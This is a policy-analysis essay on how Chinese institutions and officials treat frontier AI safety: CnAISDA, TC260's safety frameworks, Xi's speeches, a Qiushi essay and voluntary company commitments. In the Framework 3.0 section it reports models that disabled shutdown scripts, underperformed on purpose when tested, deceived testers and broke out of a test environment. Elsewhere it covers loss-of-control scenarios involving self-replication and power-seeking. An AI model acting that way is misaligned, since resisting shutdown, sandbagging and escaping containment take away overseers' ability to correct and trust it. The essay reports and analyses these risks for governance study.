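The British and Chinese institutes differ less in legal powers than in resources. The British institute began as a research body without regulatory powers and relied on companies to let it test their models, but it had its own experts to do the testing. In China, the expertise and the authority belong to different organisations. The CAC can require companies to register their models, but it mostly checks them for political content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models for dangerous abilities. But in *Reporting Back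 from WAIC 2026*, written with Graylin and others, the technology analyst Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

Triolo nevertheless suspects that foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was. He sees a useful division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to govern them. This is a fair defence of the network as a way to organise research, but it is less convincing for emergencies. If a foreign institute discovered that a new Chinese model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could call CnAISDA at Tsinghua. But CnAISDA has no known power to make the developer withdraw the model, and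 would have to find a ministry that did. Triolo also thinks China still has to combine the two cities' strengths into a trusted, independent national evaluator.

### What it has done since

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, no earlier main forum or plenary at the conference had focused explicitly on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yao took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

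The session also produced a new version of the voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024 through CAICT's AI Industry Alliance. The original commitments included funding safety teams and testing models. The new version adds a promise to take part in international discussions and calls for more assessment of misuse in high-risk situations. It no longer mentions AI agents or robots by name, and it does not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent.

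Concordia AI counted five new signatories alongside the original 17, including the phone maker Honor and the telecommunications company ZTE. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. Recruiting a phone maker is easier than keeping a leading model developer and does much less to reduce catastrophic risk.

CnAISDA's known activity in 2026 has been quieter. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found that China sent a smaller delegation to the February summit than it had to Paris, and made fewer announcements. In March, according to I-AIIG (2026), CnAISDA experts met the Safe AI Forum, a foreign nonprofit, at Tsinghua. The visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme AI risks and on how to verify countries' compliance.

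CnAISDA held a larger meeting on July 18, a private evening discussion during WAIC. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of the British and American delegations. Yao named three main risks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people will become worse at thinking for themselves. He also described his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models.

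The participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. Recognition would be valuable if it let a British institute rely on a Chinese test instead of repeating it, but both sides would first have to agree on the test and trust the people running it. The participants also discussed what safety institutes should do, which was apparently still unsettled 17 months after the launch. I-AIIG does not report any agreement or joint test.

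### The Entity List

In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The United States generally justifies such listings by citing an organisation's ties to foreign military activity.

An American scientist can still discuss loss of control with a BAAI researcher, but it is much less clear whether the scientist can share unpublished testing software or explain how to run a particular test. AI Frontiers predicts that this uncertainty will deter even legal contact. A cautious university lawyer would probably advise against anything whose legality is unclear.

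BAAI is only one of CnAISDA's eight members, but losing it is awkward because CnAISDA's main purpose is to promote international cooperation, which IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* judged was probably BAAI's main contribution to AI safety. An American who joins a project with the whole network also has to consider whether anything they share will reach BAAI.

Other routes to cooperation remain open, as BAAI's work with Singapore shows, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations in the past. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British institute's testing software, Inspect, for its own evaluations in 2025. This sort of cooperation needs very little diplomacy because British researchers publish the software for anyone to download.

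Chinese contacts at WAIC in 2026 asked Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, for one thing more than any other, which was the removal of organisations from American blacklists. They presented it as a goodwill gesture that would require little of the United States. Sceptics reply that it would give China real capabilities in return for goodwill alone. The lobbying Graylin describes came from Alibaba and Tencent, so it might not help BAAI even if it succeeded.

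American politics is a further obstacle. The Trump administration gave less emphasis to safety, and in June 2025 it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the centre kept many of its functions. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, records that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue on AI between the two governments. Washington may therefore have less need of CnAISDA as a go-between. But American officials could use the dialogue to clarify which kinds of joint safety testing the Entity List allows, which CnAISDA cannot do on its own.

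## How far have these concerns entered state policy?

CnAISDA cannot order a company to withdraw a model, so any binding limit on dangerous AI has to come from the party leadership and the ministries. By late 2026 both were using many of the scientists' terms. Xi Jinping had spoken of the need to prevent loss of control, and the CAC's standards committee had described models that deceive their testers. But China's binding rules still dealt mainly with content, personal data and the treatment of users, while the warnings about catastrophe appeared in speeches, essays and voluntary documents.

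### "Always under human control"

Xue Lan's committee wrote in its 2021 norms that AI should always be under human control, but the surrounding text was about a user's right to refuse a service or switch it off. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, meant the idea more literally when he told the Security Council on July 18, 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". According to MIRI, he wanted people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi also briefed the Council on extinction that month. Chinese diplomats therefore knew the argument by then, though this does not prove that Zeng influenced the ambassador.

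Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative three months later. Its clause on human control has the same Chinese wording as the 2021 norms, though the English translations differ slightly. Sheehan thinks the initiative turned a phrase from one ministry's advisers into a principle that the top leadership endorsed. But it was a diplomatic text addressed to every country. It set no test for whether people had control of a system and placed no duty on any Chinese company.

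In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is the one area where the leaders have applied the principle of human control precisely. An official can check whether a missile system follows that rule much more easily than whether a country is keeping a general promise about "human control".

### The Third Plenum clause

The long decision that the Third Plenum adopted in July 2024 has one clause on AI safety. The party's English version reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for new regulation.

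The clause does not define safety, so Sheehan looked at where the drafters had put it. It appears in the decision's section on national security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and the monitoring of biological threats. The line just before it is about cybersecurity. The decision deals with AI-generated content in a different section. He concluded that the leaders meant large threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, rather than banned content.

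Later official writing was less consistent. An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", which are concerns quite different from an epidemic. But an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models to be safe and controllable.

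The placement Sheehan points to is good evidence of the scale of harm that worried the leaders, but weaker evidence of what they thought would cause it. Criminals using AI to shut down a power grid would fit the list as well as an AI that escaped its developers.

### The Politburo session and Xi's 2026 speech

Zheng Nanning lectured to the Politburo on AI in April 2025. As usual, the official summary reported Xi's remarks and almost nothing of the lecture. Most of Xi's remarks were about self-reliance in chips and software and spreading AI through the economy. On risk, he called for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", an old phrase that often meant independence from foreign technology.

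Xi used the same list of measures on July 17, 2026, in his first appearance at WAIC, but he gave them a different purpose. In the translation MIRI quotes, the laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency systems would "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This is the clearest change in his language on the subject. "Controllable" can mean that no foreign supplier can cut off a technology, but a warning about losing control of fast-moving AI is hard to read that way.

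The older phrase was still in use ten days later, when Southern Daily's *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径* (2026) ("Accurately Grasping AI's Development Logic and Governance Path") quoted Xi as wanting AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily.

Safety was the second of four main points in Xi's speech, after openness and innovation. He proposed no threshold at which a developer should stop. In Washington that September, he repeated the call for human control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but that neither agreed to slow anything down.

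### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has released a new version of its framework every September since 2024, at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week.

#### Version 1.0 (2024)

TC260 presented the first version as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The committee described it as "essential technical guidance" for a secure, reliable, fair and transparent AI industry (China Daily, 2024). Most of it covered familiar problems, but the committee also warned that AI could help non-experts design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to The Straits Times, it was the first Chinese framework to explicitly describe a scenario in which people lose control of a future AI. The committee could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources without permission, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete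 with people for control.

#### Version 2.0 (2025)

The second version specified that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could trigger that scenario. It also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the framework's governing principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

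TC260 also added much more on deliberate misuse. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. To address those risks, TC260 proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. For weapons, it suggested removing sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material from training data, which a developer could do before releasing a model.

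A new grading scheme sorts risks by how an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious". The scheme could help a regulator treat a hospital's diagnostic system more strictly than a translation app. It would work less well for a model that behaves harmlessly in a small trial but dangerously elsewhere, because the grade depends on what officials already know about the model.

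In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) credits professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies with drafting the document. Sheehan and Singer found research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official commentary, thought the document had brought AI's existential risks into policy considerations.

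#### Version 3.0 (2026)

TC260 published the third version on September 14, 2026, about two months after Xi's speech. Its opening sentence repeats one from the speech almost word for word. The preface goes further than the earlier scenarios and says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their control.

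The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is in its account of what models do now. It includes "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the faults of models themselves, alongside ordinary problems such as false statements. To complete a task, a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, hide its real abilities, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions.

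A box in TC260's text gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose. Another model, trying to improve its test score, broke out of its isolated environment and into a real system. TC260 does not name the company, but the last example closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test.

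Version 3.0 also has a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, several times the length of the one on trustworthy AI. The document predicts that agents will launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing legitimate goals. It also warns that the safeguards of open-weight models can be removed and that developers cannot repair every copy.

The framework's only commitment on catastrophic risk itself is to "actively research" principles on which countries might agree, and the same paragraph calls AI innovation the "first priority". The framework also lists foreign export controls that might cut off China's supply of chips among the "safety/security" risks of computing hardware, so an official could advance its safety agenda by supporting Chinese chip production.

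新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* Released"), the official announcement, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that helped write this version, but mentions research institutes and companies only in general terms.

### Zhou Bowen's working group

TC260 set up its AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, on March 20, 2026, and put Zhou Bowen in charge. Zhou has warned about advanced AI, and his appointment is the clearest case of a scientist with such concerns gaining a formal role in Chinese policy. Until then, TC260 had handled AI mainly through a group on emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing.

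The chair matters because TC260's documents can become rules that companies must follow. The committee published a plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0. By October 2025, some of the planned standards, those on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. WG9's job includes proposing a system of standards, so Zhou has a say in which parts of the later frameworks companies will have to take seriously.

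At the group's first meeting, on March 31, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted countries to recognise the results of each other's safety tests. Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year, as Concordia AI reports:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI imitates a person
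- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information.

Work on agents and guardrails could reduce the risk of losing control, but no item on the list mentions dangerous biological knowledge, deception or self-replication. The list shows what Zhou inherited rather than what he would have chosen, because it came out so soon after the first meeting. His deputies, who come mostly from traditional security bodies, may be content with it.

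Zhou's laboratory also builds models, and its competitors will have to follow the standards. They therefore have reason to watch the group closely, which may push Zhou towards standards that the whole industry can accept.

### Company commitments

The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are voluntary. The version released at WAIC the following July is also voluntary, and it added the prevention of frontier risks. According to Wang Miao in the technology site IT之家 (2025), CAICT presented the new version with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, and said that CAICT would help companies carry out the commitments through public disclosure and testing.

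A commitment to prevent frontier risks means little until someone defines those risks. A company could satisfy the wording by testing whether its chatbot gives instructions for making poisons, or by building a whole team to study deception. Outsiders could see which it had done if it published its safety results, but Chinese developers have done so for very few of their models.

In early February 2026, shortly before the OpenClaw agent spread across China, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents, also through CAICT's AI Industry Alliance. These commitments are voluntary too. The alliance can embarrass a company that breaks them, or perhaps withhold a certificate, but it cannot impose fines.

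### Rules for agents and plans for a law

The CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The departments expect developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside tampering with data and algorithms.

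This is the closest the government has come to turning the idea of human control into instructions for developers. Under the guidelines, if an agent that manages a company's payments starts sending money to the wrong accounts, its developer should be able to notice, stop it, and reverse the damage. The same tools would help with a more dangerous agent, as long as it did not hide what it was doing or disable its off switch. The guidelines seem to be meant for problems like the payment errors, while Framework 3.0 describes the harder problem of an agent that does hide its actions or disable the switch.

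A national AI law could make such requirements much stronger, and two groups of legal scholars have been trying to shape one. In early 2026 the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its model law that address the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. Developers would have to monitor and assess those risks and take technical steps to prevent catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote that risks were moving from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They proposed safety standards for frontier technology and rules on accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI thinks any national law is now more likely to include such provisions.

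For years the government seemed in no hurry to act on these concerns. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding obligations for AI developers. Concordia AI sees this as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws. Geopolitechs similarly reports that the CAC has relied on TC260's technical documents since it finished its rules on generative AI.

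In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, sounded more eager, telling a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. Research is an early stage, and the important question is whether a law would require developers to test for catastrophic risks before they release a model. Both groups of scholars want safety oversight throughout a system's life cycle, which could include such tests, but officials could limit a law to data protection, labelling and content.

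### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the party's main journal of theory, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and this might even threaten human survival, Qing Yuan wrote.

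Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post notes that the Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* can mean "intelligence explosion", but that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the sentence is alarming on either reading, since it mentions conflicting goals and a threat to human survival.

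*Qiushi*'s website had carried a milder discussion in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"; Zhong Yan, 2026) cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people would lose control of AI, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who thought the risk was real, and blamed the accident partly on America's market-led approach to AI. The November essay appeared in the journal itself and stated the danger directly, without citing a foreign expert or giving the sceptics' side.

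It is less clear who wrote the essay, because Qing Yuan appears without a job title or institution, and the name may well be a pen name, which is common in party publications. Officials can learn from an essay in *Qiushi* what they can safely say, and sometimes what the leadership wants them to think about. The essay is not an order to a ministry, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may see it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. On November 27 the journal's website repeated the passage word for word in an article under a different byline, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a mistake.

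The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing wants countries to draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but also to leave industry room to experiment. The essay does not call for slower development. Because the great powers do not trust each other, it recommends that they start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This might build some trust, but it would not directly address the danger of AI with goals of its own. The essay covers that danger in one sentence, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

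### Which documents are binding?

In general, the documents with the least legal force discuss catastrophic risk most openly:

| Document | Date | Force | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI | 2023 | Binding regulation | Little; mainly content |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | 2025 | Binding law | No specific duty for AI developers |
| Measures on human-like AI services | 2026 | Binding regulation | Little; mainly protects users |
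| Third Plenum decision | 2024 | Party policy | Possible, but undefined |
| Guidelines on AI agents | 2026 | Government guidance | "Operational loss of control" |
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | 2024–2026 | Voluntary | Loss of control; help with weapons |
| Company commitments | 2024, 2025 | Voluntary | "Frontier risks", undefined |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | Diplomatic text | Human control as a principle |
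| Xi's WAIC speech | 2026 | Political direction | Loss of control |
| *Qiushi* essay | 2026 | Commentary | Threat to human survival |

The human-like AI measures show where regulators have been willing to act. They apply to services such as companion chatbots, and *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin, reports that they took effect in mid-July, the same week as Xi's speech. Teenagers' emotional dependence on chatbots is an existing problem with obvious victims, so regulators can write a rule about it much more easily than one about a deceptive model that nobody has yet detected.

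Suppose a company finds that its new model can tell when it is being tested and hides some of its abilities. The registration rules require the company to check the model for banned content. Framework 3.0 describes this behaviour as a fault, but it is voluntary, so the company has no legal duty under it to look for the fault, report it or delay the release. TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies helps organisations grade and respond to incidents, but it does not explicitly address frontier risks.

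The table could understate the importance of speeches. Chinese officials pay close attention to Xi's wording, and Framework 3.0 repeated it within two months. His speech may influence the next set of rules more than any voluntary standard does, even though companies can legally ignore the speech.

### How much of this came from the scientists?

The documents show a few scientists taking part directly. Xue Lan chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and Zhou chairs WG9. Research laboratories and universities helped with Framework 2.0. TC260's January 2026 draft guide to AI application security lists the Shanghai AI Innovation Centre, apparently the registered name of Zhou's laboratory, as one of its drafters. The 22 listed bodies also include two state banks, several ministries' data centres, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, so the listing doesn't show that the laboratory decided anything.

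Access to the public or the leadership is weaker evidence that these concerns have entered policy. In January 2026, *People's Daily* printed a conversation with Zeng Yi about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"). It gave him a very large official audience but does not connect him to any policy. Zheng's lecture reached the country's top leaders, but nobody outside the room knows whether he discussed loss of control.

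Other claims of influence depend on similar wording. The strongest concerns the clause on human control, because Xi's initiative used the exact phrase that Xue's committee had used two years earlier, though no public record shows who put it there. "Preventing loss of control" also seems to have reached Xi from below, since it was a principle in Framework 2.0 ten months before he used a similar phrase in Shanghai. His speechwriters may have taken it from TC260, or both may have used what was by then a common expression.

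The scenario in Framework 1.0 closely resembles the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier. Both include AI that copies itself and seeks power. But TC260 had already listed self-replication as a long-term risk in February 2024, a month before that meeting, so its interest predates the red lines. The framework's warning about "self-awareness" is closer to the one about machine consciousness in the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun. The drafters could have read that paper, or the Western books that Gao and Huang had read.

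Framework 3.0 cites reports of models that resisted shutdown and broke out of tests, and Zhong's July article begins with the OpenAI incident. The drafters' own examples suggest that accidents at American companies did as much to get these dangers into the 2026 text as any Chinese professor's advice. Chinese scientists had been describing the dangers for years, though, and may have helped officials understand the reports.

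## Is the concern sincere, and how much does it count for?

Nobody can check what China's scientists and officials privately believe about AI, but different motives would lead to different behaviour. Five motives could explain the warnings: real fear, scientific prestige, a seat in international talks, gain for an institution or company, and political control in the name of safety. The same person can have several at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against the others.

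### Real fear

Scientists who were really afraid would probably have spoken before there was much to gain from it, and they would warn people in China as well as foreigners.

Some of these scientists raised concerns before there were any AI safety summits to attend or safety institutes to lead. Andrew Yao was discussing AI safety around 2020, and Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen co-wrote their paper on uncontrolled AGI in 2021.

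They have also said a great deal at home. Karson Elmgren, who writes Logogram, collected statements by Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and found that most were in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. Elmgren therefore thinks it quite unlikely that the scientists mainly want to fool foreigners into believing China is careful. If that is their aim, they are pursuing it very badly, because their main effect has been on Chinese public opinion.

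This is good evidence against the view that the whole discourse is aimed at foreign audiences. It cannot show that the speakers are sincere, since people also perform for domestic audiences, and Elmgren deliberately chose three of the scientists who talk about safety most.

Limits on public speech make sincerity harder to judge. Chinese experts can speak most freely on questions the leadership has not settled, so the date of a statement matters. In 2021 China had no official position on an intelligence explosion, and nobody had to write about one. By late 2026 Xi Jinping had called for measures against loss of control, so a professor who said the same was taking little risk. Reassuring statements are also weaker evidence of sincerity when they match the official position. Gao said that "development is paramount" less than three months after the Foreign Ministry had denounced the American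 call for a slowdown. That was a safe thing to say, but he may well have meant it, since he already thought AGI was distant in 2024.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that China has directed its leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they reveal sensitive information. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports. Foreigners therefore have fewer chances to hear what the people closest to the best Chinese models think of those models.

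Scholars can still propose drastic measures, especially ones that would strengthen the government. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in an academic journal in 2025 that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. According to Concordia AI, he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or release of particular AI technologies under strict conditions. More boldly for a scholar in China, he also wrote that the law should stop AI from improperly expanding the power of public bodies as well as private ones.

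### Is there "no parallel conversation"?

In June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank in Washington, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". He worried less about dangerous American AI than about the United States moving too slowly because it was busy imagining everything that could go wrong.

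His suspicion was wrong when he voiced it. BAAI had held its forum on AI safety two years earlier, the party's Third Plenum had called for an AI safety oversight system, and Chinese researchers were publishing regularly on frontier safety. The discussion has also reached other fields, including international relations, where Xiao Xi of Jilin University later published a long essay warning that models with their safeguards removed could make it easier for terrorists to obtain and rebuild dangerous biological materials.

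Western warnings reach Chinese readers too. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential account on the social network WeChat, covered a January 2026 essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. AI Era published a faithful and earnest summary the day after the essay appeared.

The word "parallel" is partly apt, though. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate sets speed against the party's control of information, data and social order. Many ordinary people may not be having either debate. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that AI doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many in China. In its hypothetical scenario, Beijing responds to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting off the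 internet and arresting those responsible. That might work against a program in one Chinese data centre, but it would not stop copies running abroad.

Mahnken's deeper worry was about speed, and the existence of a debate does not resolve it. He could be wrong about that debate and still be right that it has done little to slow Chinese developers.

### Scientific prestige

Elmgren finds it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety largely to place themselves among a global class of farsighted technical thinkers. He thinks this is most likely when someone's interest is recent and they have done little substantial work.

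By that standard, prestige may explain some of the signatures on the Beijing red lines, such as those of Zhang Peng and Li Hang, the two company figures who had shown little concern before. However, Zhang's company later joined the Seoul commitments.

The heads of the two big state-backed laboratories are harder to judge. Zhou Bowen says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but he began to speak publicly about safety much later, so the claim looks a little convenient. But his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, which would have been unnecessary if he only wanted to look farsighted. Huang was already writing in 2015, long before it was fashionable, about machines that might surpass people, but BAAI has produced little safety research under him.

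Prestige explains the government's documents less well. Few people become famous by drafting a technical framework for TC260.

### A seat in international talks

If diplomacy were the main motive, Chinese institutions would talk about catastrophic risk when foreigners were listening and lose interest afterwards.

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse in July 2025, at a conference session with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Four months later, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in Chinese that did not discuss those risks, which Concordia AI found surprising.

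The official talks between China and the United States in Geneva in May 2024 also fit the view that the Chinese government mainly wanted to be included in such discussions. Singer and Sheehan write that the Americans brought some of their best technical people to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation came more from foreign affairs and had other priorities. The talks stalled. China's choice to send diplomats could also mean that it distrusted the Americans or had not yet decided what it thought.

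The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the CnAISDA network the result of "years of strategic positioning" by influential policy figures, but also traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. These origins are compatible, since worried people often look for an official position from which to act. Zhou Hui's essay also combines concern with strategy, arguing for regulation both because superintelligence might be deadly and because regulation would give China more influence over global rules.

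Other evidence counts against the diplomatic explanation. The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, is China's best-known forum on internet governance, and would have been an easy place for the leadership to impress foreigners with its concern about AI safety. Zeng Yi's expert group released a report on threats to human survival there in November 2025, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

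Translating TC260's Framework 3.0 into English was routine, since the CAC had also released the first two versions in English. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, by the newspaper columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), describes the English edition as clearly meant for Western readers and doesn't mention the earlier translations. Official Chinese warnings also grew stronger in 2025 and 2026, after Washington had become less interested in AI safety. If Chinese officials had cared about AI safety only as a way into American-led meetings, they would probably have dropped it. They may have seen a chance to lead instead, which would still be a diplomatic motive, so the timing weakens the diplomatic explanation but doesn't rule it out.

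### Institutional and commercial gain

Zhang Bo has the clearest commercial interest because he is chief scientist of the AI security company RealAI. If that interest shaped his warnings, he would focus on faults that companies have now and will pay to fix. He did roughly that in 2022, when he stressed the weaknesses of existing systems and dismissed the idea of AI-made weapons.

However, he has also said for years that an intelligent machine cannot be completely obedient, which means that no product will ever fully solve the problem. This would be an unusual way to promote safety products, though a cynic could reply that an unsolved problem keeps up demand for them. His call to restrict machines that are more intelligent than people would not obviously help RealAI either.

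A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's claims against other evidence. Zhang's central claim, that people cannot reliably predict what neural networks will do, passes this check easily because many researchers with no such interest say the same.

Institutions also compete for official roles. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai both hoped to become China's AI safety institute, and CAICT awards certificates to companies that pass its tests. But anyone who mainly wanted money would have picked another subject. State grants for alignment research have been small, and independent safety researchers have almost no funding. Helping companies comply with content rules probably pays much better. Lee finds that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking those rules than about any future dangerous capability, because a violation could put them out of business.

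### Political control under the name of safety

Official standards put banned content first, and regulators enforce the parts that cover it most, as one would expect if "safety" were mainly a name for political control.

Alex Colville made the fullest case for this view in a 2025 article for the China Media Project. He was responding to a growing belief among Western researchers that China's ideas about AI safety were converging with their own. He cited Matt Sheehan and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

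Colville's best example is the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer had pointed to it as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers. The pledge promises red-teaming, which the CAC's standards also require, and those standards put political content first. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. The CAC had been preparing the standards since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. Colville concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what "safety" means in the pledge. He adds that Zhipu often sends people to international safety meetings, yet its chatbot told him there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan.

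The facts are convincing, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. A company must follow the CAC's rules whatever it thinks of them, and it can test the same model both for forbidden remarks about Taiwan and for help with a pathogen. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The content rules do not require those tests.

Sheehan also has a more hopeful reading, in which the official meaning of AI safety is widening. He and Singer argue that it mostly meant content control before ChatGPT, and that senior academics close to the government then began to press for action on catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. They also suggest that chatbots may worry censors less than they used to. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before, and officials seem confident that they can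 control what these models write. A forbidden chatbot answer about Tiananmen also reaches only one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

Official language on loss of control has since moved in the direction Sheehan described, while the binding rules have stayed much as Colville described them. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay setting out six categories of AI risk. As Lee reports, he began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake recordings and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might cause unrest. He wanted stronger party leadership, tighter control of online information and more Chinese technology, but did not call for slower AI development.

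Censorship still cannot explain everything in the official documents. The warning that a model might rewrite its own shutdown script, for example, does not help censors. The party's general fear of losing control may make it take such warnings more seriously. Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control." Xi may want people to control AI while the party controls those people.

Colville also points out that some Western lists of catastrophic risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. Chinese scientists can discuss human extinction in public much more easily than this use of AI.

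### How high a priority is it?

Officials can take a danger seriously and still leave it near the bottom of their list. CAICT did so in November 2025, in the report that left out chemical and biological weapons. It ranked risks by how severe they were, how likely they were and how mature the technology behind them was:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Not stated | High |
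| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

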